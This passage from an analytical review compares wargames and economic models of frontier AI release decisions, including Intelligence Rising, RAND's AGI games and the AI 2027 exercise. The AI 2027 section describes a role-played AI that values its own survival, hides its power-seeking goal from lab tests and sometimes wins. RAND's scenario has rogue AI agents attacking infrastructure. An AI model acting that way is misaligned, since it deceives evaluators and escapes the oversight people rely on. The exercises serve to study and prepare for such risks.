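The rules also handicap governments in a less obvious way. A company can choose its next project from the technology tree, while a government has to invent its policies and can take only two actions every two years. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing frontier AI, but the study excludes every game that used it. Its conclusion that government players weren't inventive enough therefore comes only from games in which they had to devise policies without a list to choose from. A comparison with the excluded games could show whether ready-made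 policies lead governments to act sooner.

American politics made policy less stable. The game holds a US election every two rounds, decided by dice and in-game events. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher says race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But the facilitators found that even American players were poor at switching between the roles of presidents from different parties, so the disruption may partly reflect how the players, most of them from Europe and the United States, imagine a Republican administration.

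The same caution applies to China's good safety record in the game. The Chinese government team usually took safety at least as seriously as the American one, but most of its players were not Chinese.

### Cooperation imposed by governments

Companies seldom restrained themselves for long without government pressure. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalised its AI company. The American government more often partnered with one, and the company frequently kept the final say over deployment even though the government had become responsible for defending it.

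In a few games, players reached an international agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it wanted to comply or cheat. At least one party usually tried to cheat, although cheating was harder the more the parties had invested in verification.

These agreements have the same weakness as the conditional commitment in the two-firm game, since each party has to see what the others have done. But there were few of them, and the facilitator decided how easy they were to break, so the study doesn't show how much verification would be enough.

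According to the facilitators, the best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and signed agreements with strict checks. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll. The facilitators' recommendation that governments prepare for possible nationalisation goes further than this evidence supports. Nationalisation solved a coordination problem between teams in the game, but the rules don't account for the possibility that a civil service might run an AI lab badly.

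### Does the game return its designers' assumptions?

The most general objection to a wargame is that its designers build in the result they later report. They decide who the players are, what the technology can do and which outcomes count as failure. Players who behave sensibly under those rules seem to confirm the designers' view of the world.

*Intelligence Rising* is open to this objection. Its technology tree leads to enormously powerful AI, and the designers made progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. They did this because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously and because a shorter timescale kept the politics familiar. According to the slides, teams must also assign all their talent in every round, so they can put it into safety but can't leave any unused. Avin and colleagues reported in 2019 that players kept pursuing more advanced technology as hard as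 they could, even when its value was unclear, and the later rules make some of that behaviour compulsory.

The facilitator's judgement matters most in deciding whether an advanced system is safe, since a safety failure is the main risk of deploying one. The three facilitators made this decision in different ways. Nobody has tested how much the findings depend on which of them ran a game, although Epstein ran a similar test with AI adjudicators.

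The designers reply that players can ignore the prepared options and invent their own, and some founded new organisations or proposed products that weren't in the rules. They also point to the discussion after the game, when players talk about what surprised them and record where they disagree with a ruling, so the facilitator can learn that an assumption was wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report results that no rule required. For example, players representing China and its AI company often spent most of the game at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams.

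They add that the exaggerated pace of progress later proved "surprisingly more accurate" than they had intended. This is some support for their picture of the technology, though the assessment is their own, and it doesn't show that they were right about how companies and governments behave. They also admit that the game missed the leading role of start-ups and that companies that publish open weights are hard to represent in it, which are large gaps for a game about releasing AI.

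To support role play more broadly, Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other were much more accurate. It is hard for one person to work out how several opponents will respond to one another, but a group can act out those responses. The researchers could compare these predictions with known outcomes, whereas the results of *Intelligence Rising* can't be checked this way because no company has yet faced the game's final decision.

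The objection is therefore strongest for results that follow almost directly from the rules, such as companies outpacing governments, and weaker for choices that players could easily have made differently. A formal model also depends on its assumptions, but anyone can change one of its numbers and solve it again. Testing a rule change in this game, such as adding a way for all four teams to win together, would mean playing many more games. The designers would like other groups to build and run their own versions so they can compare results.

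### Evaluations and games since 2024

According to CSER, the designers also survey players before and after each game and observe them during play, and a series of publications will follow. A study based on surveys and interviews is under way, according to the 2025 article. Neither effort seems to have led to published results so far. The facilitators have the impression that players leave with a stronger sense that AI could change the world quickly, and that they pay more attention to cybersecurity and computing power. Surveys could test whether players' beliefs change in this way, but not whether the new beliefs are correct.

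There is no later analysis comparable to the study of the 43 games, although play has continued. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, had an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's register. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to bring the game to officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

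A 2026 documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, has more senior players. According to Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), they include the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States. Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*, the film-makers' fundraising page, describes a wargame about AI escalation with senior technologists, military strategists and policymakers. It isn't clear whether they played by the same rules. If they did, the film could show whether people with real experience of power are any more willing to delay.

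## The AI 2027 exercise and RAND's games on advanced AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, a company has to build a powerful AI system before it can decide whether to deploy it. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and RAND's games on advanced AI take technical progress as given and look at how people respond. Some players in the AI Futures Project's exercise represent companies, while RAND's players usually represent a government and learn from a briefing what a company has done.

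### A dozen players, one of them the AI

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems become very good at AI research, which speeds up progress until superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous for humanity, and the choices of the American and Chinese governments and other powerful groups determine which one happens.

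The exercise lets players look for other endings. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers to run it for others or help them run it themselves.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, took part in a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, compared with two years in *Intelligence Rising*, so a company could delay a release by a realistic amount of time.

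Adler played the AI. At the start he rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The roll gave him a character that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. The AI became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful systems.

Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so if the other players contain the AI, that is weak evidence that a real company could. A win for the AI isn't conclusive either, because the facilitator judges which of its plans would work.

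### What a company can still decide

The scenario fixes how fast AI improves, so a company can't discover that its research has stalled or that a rival was further behind than it thought. A dice roll determines the AI's starting values before any company has made a choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

Companies that don't know a system's values can still test it, release it, keep it for their own research or negotiate with a government. As an invented example, suppose the dice make half of all AIs misaligned, meaning that these AIs pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a company's tests catch 60 per cent of misaligned systems and never reject an aligned one, a system that passes still has a 29 per cent chance of being misaligned, so the company might keep testing after a good result.

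The organisers have also run variants of the exercise. In one, an unusually cautious US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was the cautious one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, so it had little to offer an American government and a leading lab that did not share its fears.

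In that second session, the labs tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway, and failed to detect its goal of gaining power. For part of the game, the public had no access to the best model, which had nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of the rest. The public had access to frontier models in another phase, but that made little difference to the outcome.

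In this exercise, withholding a dangerous system from customers doesn't remove the danger, because the company may run it on its own computers for months before deciding whether to sell it. In most of the formal models, by contrast, an unreleased system does no harm.

The organisers do not appear to have published a record of how their sessions ended. Two sessions with different players and dice rolls can't show how much it mattered which government was cautious. According to *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, an explanatory guide, the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The exercises helped shape the scenario, which now sets the pace of later exercises, so a later session that resembles *AI 2027* does little to confirm it.

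### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's Infinite Potential games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. The games are meant to show what officials would need to know and have ready.

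A game takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. In many games, the players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players discuss their aims and options and advise the president on a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes unexpectedly, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their advice. Some games end with a discussion of how someone could have prevented the crisis.

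In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended on who they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

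### Who played, and how RAND drew its findings

RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. The next table adds up the participant figures that Smith and colleagues give.

| Exercise | Current or former US officials | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the same game. The findings therefore largely reflect what policy analysts think officials would need. Smith and colleagues don't compare the fourth group with the others, though such a comparison would be useful.

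A note-taker recorded the issues players discussed, the capabilities they wanted and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought the government should write. The notes also covered needs that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the games then reviewed the notes and picked out the issues that players' judgements seemed to depend on.

This is a reasonable way to compile a list of problems, but it leaves a lot to the analysts' judgement. Smith and colleagues often report whether a point came up in one, two or all four games, but not how many players agreed with it. They also made small changes to the scenario between games. They plan to run the scenario again with players who already have some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as the ability to attribute an attack quickly. If they kept everything else the same, they could test whether a capability changes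 the players' decisions.

RAND has run many more games than these four. Rich Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the programme's first year or so, or about 13 players per game. He describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

In 2026, RAND combined observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two were about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In the Business and Civil Society scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders instead of representing governments, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil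 Society Scenario* (2026).

All 26 of RAND's games used scenarios in which advances in AGI outpace governance. RAND collected the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players considered important in such a crisis. Running that many games makes the list less likely to reflect one unusual group, but it doesn't help estimate how likely governance is to fall behind, because the scenarios assume that it does.

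RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven other games about societal conflict, played between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the Principals Committee. In the games, China ran an information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, and the crisis escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

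The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. They thought the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. RAND recommends that AI companies make credible safety commitments and that the government form partnerships with developers before a crisis. No player was assigned the role of a developer, so the games couldn't show what a company would want in return.

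### When the developer's decision is in the briefing

A developer's choice plays a larger part in the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

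The players' advice depended on how much they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage wanted to act aggressively, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The players had to estimate the first-mover advantage and disagreed about its size, whereas both firms in Qi's timing game know its value.

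The players represent only the government's side of the bargain. If the committee offers the company money in return for a three-month delay, no player can respond for the company by accepting the offer, asking for more or threatening to launch anyway. The game can therefore show what officials would offer, but not whether the offer would work.

A fixed decision also affects which policies look useful. Suppose an early release does 10 units of harm. The developer releases early 80 per cent of the time without a fine and 30 per cent of the time with one. An emergency team would reduce the harm from an early release by 3 units. The next table uses these invented numbers to show the average harm each policy prevents.

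| Policy | Developer can still choose | Early release has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for early release | 5.0 | 0 |
| Emergency team | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The fine is twice as useful as the emergency team while the developer can still respond to it, but useless after the release. A game that starts after a release therefore tends to favour emergency measures. Discussing prevention at the end of the game helps, but the players still have to guess how the developer would have responded.

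This may have influenced the results of *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, which is close to a real question about access. But they ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. That is a natural priority for people who have just learned of a pandemic, and they might have ranked model restrictions higher if the game had started before anyone had access to the model.

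### A government that has backed the developer

Among these exercises, a series that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, comes closest to a decision about restricting a model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

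Criminals in the scenario are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, another developer's open-weight model appears, with equal capabilities and few safeguards.

In the first turn, the government still had some influence over the developer, but using it would have meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset that the state had paid for. The fine in the two-firm game has neither drawback, since the regulator collects it automatically. The officials also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they depended on the developer's possibly biased account.

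Restricting FlowGPT now achieves much less than it would have in the first turn, because criminals can use the open-weight rival instead. A leak or a rival's public release would have much the same effect in Landolt and colleagues' game about giving defenders early access. The European exercise adds a political risk, since the cabinet could face the full consequences of acting against its own national champion and still not stop the attacks.

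Participants wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because they spent time debating this instead of responding. They also wanted governments to be able to test models independently, and thought public funding and procurement could give them leverage to get more information from developers. Both ideas would also be useful before a release, but the exercise begins when FlowGPT is already in use.

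### Exercises with a release at the centre

We found no 2026 exercise with published results that centered on a release decision by a laboratory, safety institute or regulator. Several had suitable participants or roles but were about something else.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a two-day meeting in Washington in July 2026, organised with the Windfall Trust. The 46 participants included leaders from frontier AI labs, trade unions and international organisations. They considered two possible futures for AI and worked backwards to what people should do in 2026. Their proposals were mostly economic, such as using taxes and public procurement to share the wealth from AI. They also supported wider access to open-source models trained on local data, to spread the benefits of AI.

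CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a day-long exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. People from government, universities and business took part. The organisers describe the findings as preliminary and urge governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging scenarios.

Epstein compared adjudicators using an exercise that has a lab, rival labs and a regulator but is about a break-in by AI agents. Contrary Research has a game based on *AI 2027* in which five teams negotiate and submit their decisions privately each round. An AI system then decides what happens, with "no dice" and "no luck" according to the rules. Epstein's results cast doubt on the "no luck" claim, since running the same AI adjudicator twice on identical moves could change the outcome.

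## How outcomes are scored, and how the score changes the answer

The models and exercises described so far score results differently, so a release that counts as a success in one can count as a failure in another.

| Case | Players | Moves | What players know | Score | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' race | Two or more teams | Choose a safety level | No capabilities, their own, or everyone's | Probability of disaster | Regulator, public |
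| Qi's timing game | Two firms | Choose a release date | Everything, including the harm | Discounted profit and welfare | Attackers, users, a regulator with choices |
| *The Oracle's Gambit* | Lab, defender, attacker | Lab sets the window; the others patch or exploit | Everything, including each other's progress | Units of damage, minus costs | Rival lab, regulator |
| Laufer and colleagues' standards game | Generalist, specialist | Bargain, invest in safety, stay out | The standard and all payoffs | Profit and product safety | Rival developer, third parties |
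| Alalawi and colleagues' populations | Users, developers, regulators | Adopt, comply, enforce | What others earn; sometimes the regulator's record | Average payoffs | Competing developers, third parties |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Two companies, two governments | Research, policy actions, deployment | Public actions and their own secrets | Victory rules and the facilitator's account | Public, attackers, smaller companies |
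| RAND's AGI games | Usually senior officials | Advise the president | A briefing with gaps | Analysts' notes on what players needed | A developer that can respond |

### Four kinds of score

The probability of disaster is the simplest score. It requires no estimate of how bad the disaster would be or how much people would gain from a system that worked. But a race that ends next year gets the same score as an equally risky one that ends in twenty years, so this score can't show whether a delay is worthwhile.

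Scoring outcomes by discounted profit or welfare puts gains, harm and delay on one scale. This makes it possible to calculate the best release date, but someone has to decide how much harm cancels out a given gain. Laufer and colleagues and Alalawi and colleagues use similar payoffs without discounting.

*The Oracle's Gambit* measures damage in abstract units, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Only the ratios between values matter. If such a week cost users $20 million, the paper's delay cost of 0.05 would mean the lab loses $1 million for each week it waits. A lab that knew both costs in dollars could use them instead of the abstract units.

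In the exercises, the score is mostly a facilitator's account of how things ended or a record of how far players met their goals. An account can include events that nobody had thought to score, such as a stolen model or a broken treaty, but it provides no fixed way to weigh a safer system against the broken treaty.

### The same game with four harm weights

Qi's timing game shows how much depends on the score. The planner's harm weight, *λ*, was 1 in the earlier results. To find the best date for other weights, let *x* = exp(−*t*), which is how far the model's quality still is from perfect. With Qi's learning rate of 1 and discount rate of 0.1, the best date satisfies

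*x*/2 + 2*λx*² = 0.1 × ((1 − *x*)/2 − *λx*²).

The left side is the benefit of waiting a moment longer, which comes from better quality and less harm. The right side is the loss from receiving the whole value of the release a moment later. The equation simplifies to

4.2*λx*² + 1.1*x* − 0.1 = 0.

| Harm weight *λ* | *x* | Best release date | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
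| 1 | 0.071 | 2.64 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 3.29 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 4.26 | 0.99 |

The first two dates appear in Qi's paper, where the first is the date a lone firm would choose. The other two follow from the same condition. If the unit of time is a year, raising the weight from 0 to 100 delays the best release by almost two years, with the same technology and firms. The firms ignore the weight, so without regulation they release on the same dates in every row.

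Setting the weight too low reduces welfare more than setting it too high here. Suppose the right weight is 100 but the planner uses 1 and has both firms release at 2.64. Welfare is then −0.07 instead of 0.62. If the right weight is 1 and the planner uses 100, welfare is 0.64 instead of 0.71. This asymmetry depends on Qi's assumption that more development always makes a model safer. If a model became more dangerous as it improved, a high enough weight would rule out release altogether.

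Including a cost of delay in the score, by contrast, favors a shorter early-access window. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, each extra week of early access costs the lab the same amount but adds less protection once defenders have probably shipped their patches. The best window ends when the added protection from another week is no longer worth the cost. In the paper's results, the window shrinks in steps as the cost rises, and it is longer when the new model improves more on the old one.

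### Whether gains can offset an irreversible loss

If gains and harms are added together, a large enough gain can justify some risk of an irreversible disaster. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024; working paper, 2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much risk would be justified. The paper covers AI as a whole rather than the release of a single model, and it assumes a single planner with no competing firms.

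In Jones's first example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. An average American values a year of life at about six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, and the planner should stop using AI when it reaches ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

When the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. The total risk of extinction over that period is one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that well-being has an upper limit, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never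 starts in either case.

In a second model, all the risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. The next table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept. Jones uses a number, *γ*, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value, and *γ* is 1 for log utility.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
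| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The argument for this kind of averaging is that every release carries some risk, so a planner who would accept no risk for any gain could never approve one. People also routinely accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. But with log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust an average that depends so heavily on *γ*, which nobody can measure at that level of wealth.

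Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also average over outcomes, but their results favour caution over speed. The planner in their model would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology if some risk always remained. That preference can reverse only if well-being has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

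An alternative is to cap the risk and report the delay separately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe to about 1 per cent and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without protection, the last model in Gan's scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. This takes 17.2 of the 30 available months if the lab uses all its computing power. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

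Under one policy, the lab does only safety research at first, then develops on its normal schedule and uses all its spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the service over five years, but all of it if the score covers only the first two years. Gan reports the risk and the lost service separately, so readers don't have to accept an exchange rate between them. The figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and someone still has to choose the cap on monthly risk. Even a cap of 1 per cent a month would allow a 26 per cent risk over 30 months.

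Even a planner who averages over possible outcomes has a reason to be careful with irreversible steps. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that a firm can scale up but not back down, so holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. They find that the regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case of what the firm might know or want by capping how far the technology may have spread by each date, and revising the cap as the regulator learns more. The regulator still averages over whether the technology is good or bad, whereas Gan limits the danger itself.

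The argument about irreversibility applies most directly to open-weight releases, although no developer can undo what attackers have already done with a model.

### Whose losses count

A company's score and society's score differ even when nothing goes wrong. In Qi's game, the first firm takes its extra customers from its rival, and the planner ignores this transfer. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team may count a rival's success as a loss, although the public gets a working system either way.

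The narrow score is the right one for predicting what a company will do, because a model that gave every firm the public's interests would predict restraint that real firms may not have. But a regulator who judged the results by Han and colleagues' measure of welfare, which counts only the firms, would approve some releases only because the model left out the people they harm.

Companies may accept more danger than is good for everyone, even if a disaster would hurt them too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce total risk, which is also a result of Stafford and colleagues' model.

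Governments face the same problem with people in other countries. Suppose *λ* is 100 when the planner counts harm everywhere, and a government counts the whole benefit of a release but only the tenth of the harm that falls on its own citizens. Its *λ* is then 10, and its best release date moves earlier, from 4.26 to 3.29. An elected government can reply that it answers to its own voters. One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observes that governments and voters already care relatively little about what happens to people abroad. That describes their behavior but gives people abroad no reason to accept the risk.

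Widening the score to include poorer people can justify taking more risk. In Jones's model, poorer people gain more from growth and are more willing to accept a risk of extinction. With an annual extinction risk of 2 per cent and *γ* at 2, a planner acting for the average American would not use AI at all. By the same formula, someone with half the average consumption would want to use it for about five years, at a total risk of 10 per cent. This assumes that the poorer person's consumption also grows by 10 per cent a year, which depends on who receives the profits.

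### The social cost of delay

Delaying a helpful model deprives some people of its benefits while they wait. Qi's planner accounts for this loss through the discount rate, and the best release date is sensitive to that rate. With *λ* at 1, halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the date from 2.64 to 3.19. Multiplying the harm weight by ten has only a slightly larger effect.

Planners will accept a higher risk of extinction if AI's benefits include longer life. In the last column of Jones's table, AI cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, and even a cautious planner would accept a risk of extinction above 25 per cent. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but an ordinary death avoided counts directly against a death from extinction.

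If AI would bring the same fall in the death rate as soon as people adopted it, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5 per cent of the population. If only expected deaths among people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile when it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. For a three-month delay, the threshold is about 0.125 points. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the threshold, because ordinary deaths mostly come late in life and extinction would also kill the young.

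In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that everyone alive will die without superintelligence, so even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His argument counts only people who already exist. A critic on LessWrong objected that the paper assumed away most of the moral and practical problems and that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the paper's stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

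Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if the death rate stays the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would think the chance of extinction is worse, since humanity can recover from losing 10 per cent of its population, and they should accept much less risk than these figures suggest.

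Jones's planner in these examples also can't make AI safer by waiting, though Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option to pause. Its table of best pauses contained a coding error. In the code published with the August 2025 correction, a pause is best in some cases.

Rules can also discourage innovation before they delay anything. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. A long wait can also delay learning about harms because, as in Choi and colleagues' model, release is sometimes the better test of safety.

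Most of these arguments concern AI as a whole, but the stakes of a single release are much smaller. If a rival already sells a similar model, a developer that waits three months may lose many customers while the public loses almost nothing. If no similar model exists, the public may lose more than the developer, because users usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. *The Oracle's Gambit* counts the lab's own loss from delay, which could be larger or smaller than the public's. The exercises mostly leave out the public's loss. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, no team represents patients waiting for a treatment, so a company that delays risks losing the race but never has to answer to anyone who needed the product.

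## The models compared with release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, AI companies released, restricted, delayed and shelved frontier models. Some of the wargames and game-theoretic models described above had predicted what companies or governments would do in such cases. Others appeared after the events and used them as examples, which shows only that the game-theoretic model can fit them. The next table separates the two groups.

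| Decision | Date | Prediction | Published first? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies release frontier models | 12–24 November 2025 | Rivals release together | No | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Unenforced commitments give way | No | Yes |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | 7 April 2026 | A company with a big lead waits longer | Yes, by a week | Yes, but for another stated reason |
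| The same decision | 7 April 2026 | A lab serves defenders first | No | Yes, but more briefly |
| US government restricts Anthropic's new models | 12 June 2026 | Governments act late | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Competing firms release | Yes | No |
| AI companies sign the White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Unenforced promises change nothing | Yes | Unclear |
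| Anthropic reveals a training delay | 30 November 2026 | No firm holds back alone | Yes | No, if the delay is real |

### Four releases in twelve days

Qi calls the releases of November 2025 the most striking confirmation that rivals release together. By the dates in the paper, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. These dates span twelve days, although Qi describes them as four releases within six days. The cluster doesn't support the paper's two-firm game, because the paper came out four months later and two firms with its payoffs would release far apart. A race for second place among several firms explains the cluster better.

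Chance may also explain why four companies released models within 12 days, depending on what counts as a release. If each company released a model every 90 days on average, at random times, a 12-day stretch with one from each would occur about once in 26 years. If each released one every 30 days, it would occur about three times a year. Three of the four models, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were decimal-numbered updates, which companies issue often.

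Qi also counts GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini (December 2023) and Claude 3 (March 2024) as early evidence of clustering, although a year separates the first from the last. If gaps of nine months and of one day both count as clustering, no set of release dates could refute the prediction.

November 2026 is a fairer test because Qi's prediction had been published by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. If each company released monthly, all three would again release within nine days of each other by chance about three times a year. Google was releasing more often than monthly, with four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

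Money is another possible reason for the timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company might want to release a new product before investors decide whether to invest, whatever its rivals are doing.

One of Qi's examples counts against Qi's game. In December 2025, after Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" and moved staff and resources to speed up the next release. In the game, a firm whose rival has already released has nothing left to race for and takes its time. Altman's reaction makes more sense if customers keep switching to the best AI model, so that each release starts a new race.

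### Promises to slow down

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. In the new policy, quoted by Futurism, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

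This is almost exactly the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and Qi treats it as direct confirmation that firms abandon restraint under competition. But Qi's paper came out a month after the revision. The promise had also lasted more than two years, whereas firms in Qi's game ignore an unenforced commitment from the start. Other motives could also explain the revision. The company filed for a stock market listing in June and might have wanted fewer promises that investors could later hold against it.

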